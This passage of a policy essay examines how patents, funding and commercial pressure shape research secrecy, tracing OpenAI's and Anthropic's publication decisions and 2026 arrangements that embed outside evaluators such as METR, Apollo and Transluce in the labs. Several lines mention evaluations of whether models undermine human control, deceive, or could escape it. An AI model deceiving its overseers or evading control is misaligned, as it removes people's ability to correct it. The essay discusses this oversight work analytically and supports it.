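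Patents had a clearer effect when companies wanted to use the inventions. Bell, the American telephone monopoly, had one of the world's best industrial laboratories. In January 1956, it settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all of its roughly 7,800 patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared how many later inventions built on Bell's patents and on similar patents from other owners. In a 2017 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the number building on Bell's patents increased by 17%, mostly because of young and small companies.

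The lasting gains came only outside telecommunications. Bell still ran the telephone network and bought most of its equipment from its own factories, so a competitor could use Bell's inventions freely and still have nobody to sell to. A published AI training method may similarly be of little use to a group that can't afford the computers to run it.

### When less follow-on work is the aim

Like the research on secrecy orders, these studies count more follow-on work as a benefit, while a safety-focused lab may want less of it. But the lab can't simply reverse the results and count any reduction as a benefit. Celera's terms reduced later research by about a quarter, a little less than the lowest estimates for peacetime secrecy orders. In the earlier formula, a reduction of that size would cut the value of a twelve-month hold from +18 to zero.

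This calculation assumes that a restriction stops harmful and protective work in equal proportion, but the mouse and Bell studies suggest that it may not. In both cases, opening access mainly brought in new people, and those already in the field had been managing fairly well without it. A restriction would therefore mostly exclude newcomers, small companies and researchers with unusual ideas. That is roughly what a lab wants for a discovery that an amateur could use to attack somebody, but nearly the opposite of what it wants for a cheaper way to train large models. In that case, the most worrying users are a handful of rich companies, which are good at getting around restrictions, and many of the newcomers would be university groups trying to check the lab's claims.

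These studies also cannot show how the effects differ between safe and dangerous discoveries. A cancer-prone mouse helps nearly everyone who wants one and poses almost no danger, so economists could count all later papers together without losing much information. A similar study of AI would have to sort follow-on papers by whether they helped people control models or only made models more capable, and many papers would do both. Ren and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks is a start, but they measured models and did not track how particular discoveries spread.

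Celera held its genes for two years at most, but the effect lasted much longer. A safety lab might likewise benefit if a short delay steers competitors toward another method that they then keep using. However, biologists had thousands of other genes to study, whereas an AI company has a strong reason to switch to any method that cuts its training bill by 90%.

### Did ownership change what scientists studied?

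Patenting does not seem to make individual scientists publish less. *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction* (Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, 2009) examines 3,862 academic life scientists. Those who patent tend to be more productive to begin with, so a simple comparison would make patenting's effect on publishing look better than it is. The study corrects for this by giving extra weight to patenters whose earlier careers made a patent unlikely, and to non-patenters whose careers made one likely, so that the two groups have similar records.

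After this correction, scientists who patented still published more papers, and the papers were, if anything, of slightly higher quality. Azoulay and colleagues also found signs, based partly on the vocabulary of the papers, that patenters were moving toward questions of commercial interest. They concluded that the usual fear about patents and public research was wrong in its simplest form. But the correction can only account for factors recorded in the data. A scientist who makes a major discovery may patent it and write five papers about it, in which case the papers result from the discovery rather than the patent.

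Norway offers a cleaner test of ownership. Norwegian professors used to have full rights to their inventions, under the *professor's privilege*. In 2003 Norway gave universities most of the rights, as in the United States. Using records of Norwegian workers, companies and patents, Hvide and Jones (2018) found that university researchers started companies and patented inventions at about half the previous rate after the change, and that the quality of their companies and patents also declined.

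The Norwegian result doesn't necessarily contradict supporters of the Bayh-Dole Act, who credit it with the growth of university start-ups, because a university can be a worse owner than the inventor but a better one than a federal agency. Norway's law took rights from professors, who lost most of the reward for commercial work, whereas the Bayh-Dole Act took them from US government agencies, which had been doing little with them.

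The Norwegian result is rather encouraging for a lab that wants its discoveries to spread slowly, because commercial use fell by half without anyone having to keep anything secret. A lab could similarly make sure that it owns what its researchers find. But the study measured companies and patents, not what professors told their colleagues, and an AI researcher who can't legally start a company around an idea can still take the idea to a job at another company.

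### Who pays for the research

*Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, examines where researchers' money comes from rather than who owns their inventions. It uses records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, linked to tax records, patents and publications. It looks for narrow fields, such as research on cardiovascular disease, in which federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40% and later recovered. Because the cuts were temporary, they probably reflected budget decisions in Washington rather than a lack of new ideas in the field.

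Researchers in the affected fields became about 80% less likely to found a technology company and about twice as likely to receive a patent in a given year. Patents were rare to start with, so this meant about one extra patent a year for every 250 researchers. The extra patents received few citations and were more likely to belong to a private company. When a company owned the patent, that company had funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

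Publications fell by about 15%, though this result did not hold in some stricter statistical tests. Basic research papers fell by 26%, and that result held in the stricter tests.

The researchers' total funding fell by 14%, but in fields where companies already paid for some research, private funding rose by about 29%, though this estimate is fairly uncertain. The shift matters partly because company contracts can restrict what researchers do with their results. A federal grant usually leaves them free to publish the results or start a company with them. Babina and colleagues reproduce a contract in which a company owns all the results of research at New York University's medical school and treats them as its confidential information. The university may use them for its own research and teaching.

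The average share of funding from private sources rose by only about 3 percentage points, which seems small compared with a doubling of patents. Perhaps a few researchers took a great deal of company money while most took none. The loss of funding could also have had other effects, for instance by pushing people out of basic research that no company would support. Babina and colleagues favor the contracts as an explanation because a shortage of money alone should have reduced patents along with everything else, but they accept that there may be several causes.

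The three studies of purpose have different findings on patents because they examined different situations. Norway reduced the inventor's share of the reward, and patenting fell. The American funding cuts pushed some researchers toward sponsors who wanted patents, and patenting rose. Azoulay, Ding and Stuart compared scientists who patented with similar ones who did not, rather than studying a change in the rules. A count of patents is therefore a poor measure of mission drift. It would be better to ask who can decide what happens to a result. In Babina and colleagues' study, that was increasingly the sponsor.

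This applies fairly directly to a safety lab. Suppose a charitable foundation stops funding a lab's interpretability team and an AI company takes over the funding. The researchers might keep working on the same questions, but if the contract gives the company first use of the results and the right to approve publications, the company now sets the lab's transfer rule.

### Short delays and uneven access

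Universities rarely kept discoveries to themselves for long. Blumenthal and colleagues counted delays of at least six months, and the American Inventors Protection Act now makes most patent applications public after 18 months. Celera's data stayed restricted for up to two years. Scientists could read how to make Harvard's mouse but found it much easier to obtain one, so DuPont kept control of it for about a decade.

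Companies willing to pay got university discoveries, as intended. Academics often got them too, by ignoring patents or asking a friend. People without money or connections were more likely to miss out, but they are not much like the competitors a safety lab worries about most.

In Campbell's survey, 28% of geneticists said they had been unable to confirm published research because they could not get the data. This is the best measure of how withholding harms protective work, because checking other people's claims is the nearest thing in genetics to testing another lab's safety method. The refusals were mostly about effort and credit, so they did not improve security.

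Owning inventions changed universities' purpose only a little. Scientists who patented kept publishing, though some seem to have moved toward commercial questions. The larger changes came when companies replaced the government as the source of funding. Ownership may have had little effect partly because universities had so little to gain from it. Their licensing income is a few percent of what they spend on research, and losing it would make little difference to most of them.

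## Commercial pressure at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have far more money at stake than most universities when they decide what to publish. Their founders worried about the dangers of AI, and both labs wrote down what they would and would not publish. Both now sell models, which makes their discoveries very valuable.

### OpenAI's promise of openness

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It said in its founding announcement that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world.

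OpenAI's founders privately expected it to share less of its work over time. Within a month of its founding, Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, wrote to Elon Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI released the email in 2024, while Musk was suing it for abandoning its mission. OpenAI's later secrecy therefore isn't by itself evidence of mission drift, although donors and new employees had heard only the public promise of openness.

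OpenAI's April 2018 charter was more candid. OpenAI still published most of its research, but it expected to publish less in future because of "safety and security concerns" and to share more research on safety, policy and standards. The charter did not give competition as a reason for publishing less.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI applied this rule to GPT-2 ten months later. In February 2019 it published a paper and the smallest of the model's four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the other three, the training code and the training data. It worried that people would use the model to write fake news, fake reviews and spam, and to impersonate others online.

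According to The Decoder, OpenAI revised its position in May and began to release larger versions gradually. It published the 355-million-parameter version that month and gave the two largest to research partners. It released the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Congress in June that the staged release was a prototype for responsible norms.

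Researchers made some use of the delay in releasing GPT-2. A Cornell team found that people rated the August model's text almost as credible as the full model's (6.7 out of 10, compared with 6.9), so holding back the full model achieved little. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, and it looked for misuse but found no strong evidence of any. The delay may have prevented some misuse, but it seems more likely that GPT-2 did not write well enough to be worth misusing.

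By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2. Most kept their versions private, but the two students at Brown published theirs that month, having used about $50,000 of cloud computing to build it. A copy of the full model was therefore public after six months, while OpenAI took nine to release its own. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent.

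Other critics doubted OpenAI's motives. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites one prominent researcher's suggestion that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya were more sympathetic, but they warned that secrecy could concentrate power in a few rich groups. They wanted established procedures for such decisions, so that labs could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

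That warning applies better to OpenAI's later models than to GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI had no product to protect and little to gain except publicity. It explained its reasons and released the full model within the year.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

In March 2019, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

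OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3, in a detailed paper in May 2020, but it sold access to the model and never released the weights. It said that sales would pay for research, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that it could stop misuse more easily on its own servers. These arguments are all reasonable, but the decision served both safety and income, so outsiders could no longer tell which had mattered more.

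The GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later. This is the clearest departure from the charter, and the evidence for it is unusually good because it comes from OpenAI's own chief scientist.

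In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It backed down in May 2025, after objections from former employees and others. That October the business became a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the directors, but the cap on profits ended. Delaware's attorney general insisted that the directors consider only the mission, not profits, when deciding on safety and security. That should help when a model is dangerous, but it probably doesn't stop the directors from keeping an ordinary training method secret to make money.

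### Why money affects methods and products differently

The formula in the opening section counts harm and benefit to the world, and leaves out what the lab itself gains or loses. Let *g* be the value to the lab of each month's lead over rivals, and *r* the sales it gives up each month by holding back a product. If the lab counts these too, then

value of withholding a method = *T*(*h* − *b* + *g*) − *c*

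value of withholding a product = *T*(*h* − *b* − *r*) − *c*

With the earlier figures of *h* = 5, *b* = 3 and *c* = 6, a secret that lasts two months was worth −2, so the lab should have published the method. If *g* is 2, its value rises to 2 × 4 − 6 = +2, and the lab keeps the method secret. A twelve-month hold was worth +18, but for a product with *r* = 3 the value falls to 12 × (−1) − 6 = −18, and the lab releases the product.

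Commercial pressure is likely to make a lab publish fewer methods and release more products, and OpenAI did both between 2019 and 2023. Holding back a product is also more convincing evidence of a lab's good intentions than holding back a paper, because only holding back the product costs the lab sales.

### Anthropic holds back Claude

Clark left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic with several former colleagues. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

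This may have lost Anthropic the position that ChatGPT took, so it is some of the best evidence that a lab put safety before income. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic was a small company with limited computing power and may not have been ready to serve millions of people. It also could not have known in 2022 how popular a chatbot would be.

In the same month, Anthropic explained its approach to publication. It divided its research into three kinds: making AI more capable, developing methods to align it, and studying how well those methods work and what happens inside models. It generally did not publish the first kind because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

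A reader pointed out that these categories did not quite match what Anthropic had done. Much of Claude's usefulness came from RLHF, which Anthropic counted as safety research, so holding back Claude had in effect held back alignment methods too. The reader suggested more caution about such methods, and about interpretability, because new model designs had drawn on it. An Anthropic researcher answered that the company treated no area as automatically safe to publish. It weighed each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating AI, and had a formal review for difficult cases.

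Case-by-case review suits discoveries such as RLHF and induction heads, which a category-based rule would have misjudged. But the researcher thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what was safe to publish, and Anthropic, unlike Conjecture, did not release its procedure. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the review has blocked a paper or whether people responsible for sales have a say in it.

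### Does safety research need the best models?

Anthropic argued in 2023 that it had to build very capable models to make them safe. Some dangers, such as a model that deceives its developers, may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. Christiano's experience supports this, since much of the research meant to follow RLHF did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. Anthropic added that a lab at the frontier can influence what other companies and governments do.

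Safety researchers need access to the best models, but they could have that without building or selling them. Several nonprofits study models built by companies. However, the companies decide how much the nonprofits may see, so a lab with its own model can do things that the nonprofits can't.

Critics also object that the argument would justify keeping up with any competitor at any speed. In an April 2023 fundraising document reported by TechCrunch, Anthropic told investors that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. In March 2024 it announced that its largest Claude 3 model beat rivals on most of the usual tests. Some people who had understood that Anthropic meant to stay slightly behind the frontier felt misled, though its 2023 statement had promised only to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities. By April 2026, Anthropic's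 Mythos Preview was months ahead of the trend.

The former OpenAI researcher who wrote about drift says that each step seems reasonable from the inside, because the frontier has moved and the safety team needs to keep up. That is a good reason to distrust a lab's own account, but it doesn't show whether the lab judged correctly, since a lab that had been right at every step would give the same account. Better evidence would be what the lab said in advance would make it stop, and whether it stopped when that happened.

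Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", and later backed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. A law would bind everyone, so it would cost Anthropic less than stopping alone, and it might suit a company already ahead. A pause of its own would be better evidence that Anthropic will resist commercial pressure. In a question published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), an MP referred to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model, but the minister's answer did not confirm it.

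### Safety, competition or fear of lawsuits

A lab that publishes less may be protecting the public, its lead over rivals or its position in court. These motives often lead to the same decision, though some details differ.

| Question | Safety | Competition | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the lab keep secret? | Results that help attackers or careless developers | Results that help rivals or make its own products look bad | Sources of training data and records of harm |
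| Whom does it tell in confidence? | People who can reduce the danger, including rivals' safety teams | Customers and partners, but not rivals | As few people as possible, since a court can demand documents |
| When does the secrecy end? | When defences are ready or the danger proves small | When rivals have the result anyway | When the lawsuits end or the law becomes clear |

Safety concerns explain the staged release of GPT-2 fairly well. However, OpenAI has apparently never published GPT-4's size or training data, and fear of misuse can hardly explain this when anyone can now download much stronger models whose makers describe their designs in detail.

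Fear of lawsuits may explain part of this secrecy. The GPT-3 paper mentioned two collections of books, and authors who sued OpenAI in June 2023 used that description to argue that one of them must have come from pirate libraries. The GPT-4 report, which gave no such details, came out before that lawsuit, but other developers were already facing copyright claims. This explanation could be tested by comparing labs that have paid for all their data with labs that have not. If the first group is just as secretive about data, lawsuits are probably not the main reason. Fear of lawsuits does little to explain why a lab would hide a model's size.

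Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it has belonged to Google since 2014 and has not converted from a nonprofit. In 2019 Google said that it reviewed research for possible abuse before sharing it. The factors it considered, which Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, concerned benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind researchers, reported a tougher process in which, besides the six-month delay for "strategic" papers, researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One of the seven could not imagine the company publishing the original Transformer paper now.

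According to the same report, DeepMind also stopped research that showed its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially GPT-4. If true, this is strong evidence of a commercial motive, because hiding a model's weaknesses doesn't make anyone safer. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and someone close to DeepMind disputed a related claim that it had blocked a paper about a weakness in ChatGPT. DeepMind became secretive at about the same time as OpenAI without changing its legal structure, which suggests that competition after ChatGPT mattered more than who owned OpenAI.

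Sometimes a lab's safety and commercial reasons for secrecy can't be separated, even in principle. A lab that thinks faster AI progress is dangerous has a safety reason to hide discoveries that would speed up its rivals, and hiding them also protects its profits. If the lab uses such a discovery itself, the safety argument for secrecy depends on the lab being more careful than everyone it is hiding the discovery from.

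### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In 2026 labs tried to let outsiders judge confidential evidence without publishing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already shown how useful this could be. Anthropic argued in a February report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate because it relied on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported that conclusion.

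In October Anthropic gave six METR employees much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR's staff received company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic could not veto their reports, but it could require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model designs. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

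These terms might have been worse. Two days earlier, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's first major findings, published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused most of the speedup.

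METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. For this report, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, a much broader allowance than the October categories, perhaps because METR had started the work in August.

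Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage by AI from which Anthropic had removed five passages. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it said so. The difference may be due to the subject matter, since it is hard to explain why a lab is speeding up without describing how it trains its models.

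However, the public also missed information that would not help a rival train a model. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

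Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, but they work for an agency that can order a bank to change. METR can only publish what it finds and hope that somebody acts on it, so redactions weaken the one power it has.

In September, Cotra (2026) made a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants agree on how to do it, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. Until there is, outsiders need to see the evidence, not just someone else's judgment of it. This seems right for a disputed question, such as how fast a lab is speeding up, but it is less persuasive for a narrow factual one, such as whether Anthropic miscounted its survey results.

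### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table shows the terms for two of them, taken from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

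| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine human control | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Nothing from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

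Both groups may tell readers if the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the agreement. The right also gives outsiders some evidence about motives, because Apollo can report it if OpenAI keeps declining to confirm awkward facts that would be of no use to a rival.

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 2026)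 reported concerns that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

The ban on publishing about internal models is the most serious restriction, because a lab's newest discoveries appear in those models first and the public has no other way to learn about them. But Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This arrangement is closer to bank examination than anything in METR's November report, if the committee is willing to overrule the company.

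### Anthropic refuses the UK Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and said it could accelerate other AI developers. White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, accepted that its absence made METR's work hard for others to verify.

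In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted a case for keeping the material from the public, but not from a committee that had to judge the risk to the country. He also thought the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

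Byrne's second request is a good test of a lab's motives, because members of Parliament do not build AI models. A lab that was worried only about speeding up its rivals should be willing to show them the report if it could trust them to keep it secret. Secrecy would be hard to ensure. If 20 members and staff read the report and each had a 99% chance of keeping quiet, there would be an 18% chance of a leak. Committees can also publish what they receive, as another Commons committee did in 2018 with internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed.

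Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting two or three people read the report in its London office without taking a copy, or by showing it to the government's AI Security Institute, which already handles secrets and could advise the committee. If Anthropic refused both options, its refusal would much more likely be due to competition or legal caution than to safety. There is already some reason for concern, because *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. On 3 December, however, the UK government described the AI Security Institute's relationship with Anthropic as strong.

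### Fewer papers and more products

Secrecy about models delayed these labs' competitors by months, and seldom by more than about a year. Anthropic held Claude back, but ChatGPT made that largely irrelevant after about eight months. In July 2023, four months after GPT-4 appeared, an analysis firm published what it said was the model's design, and other labs had comparable models within about a year. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning, partly for "competitive advantage". Four months later, DeepSeek published a similar model and an account of how it was trained.

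The groups that caught up with OpenAI were mostly well-funded companies, some of which employed its former staff. GPT-2 was the exception, because two students could afford to copy it. Today, universities and small nonprofits have the most trouble rebuilding what a lab leaves out of a paper, and they are also the most likely to check the lab's safety claims.

It is harder to say how much protective work has suffered. Labs still publish a lot of safety research, and METR learned things at Anthropic that no outsider could have learned in 2023. But other researchers can't repeat METR's analysis, which they need to do because METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

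OpenAI's purpose changed, at least regarding publication. Its charter allowed secrecy for safety, but by 2023 its chief scientist was giving competition as the main reason for it. The evidence about Anthropic is more mixed. It held back a product in 2022 and another in April 2026, which a purely commercial company probably would not have done. Yet it went from waiting for others to release comparable models to building the most capable ones, and its reasons for secrecy now include protecting its own lead.
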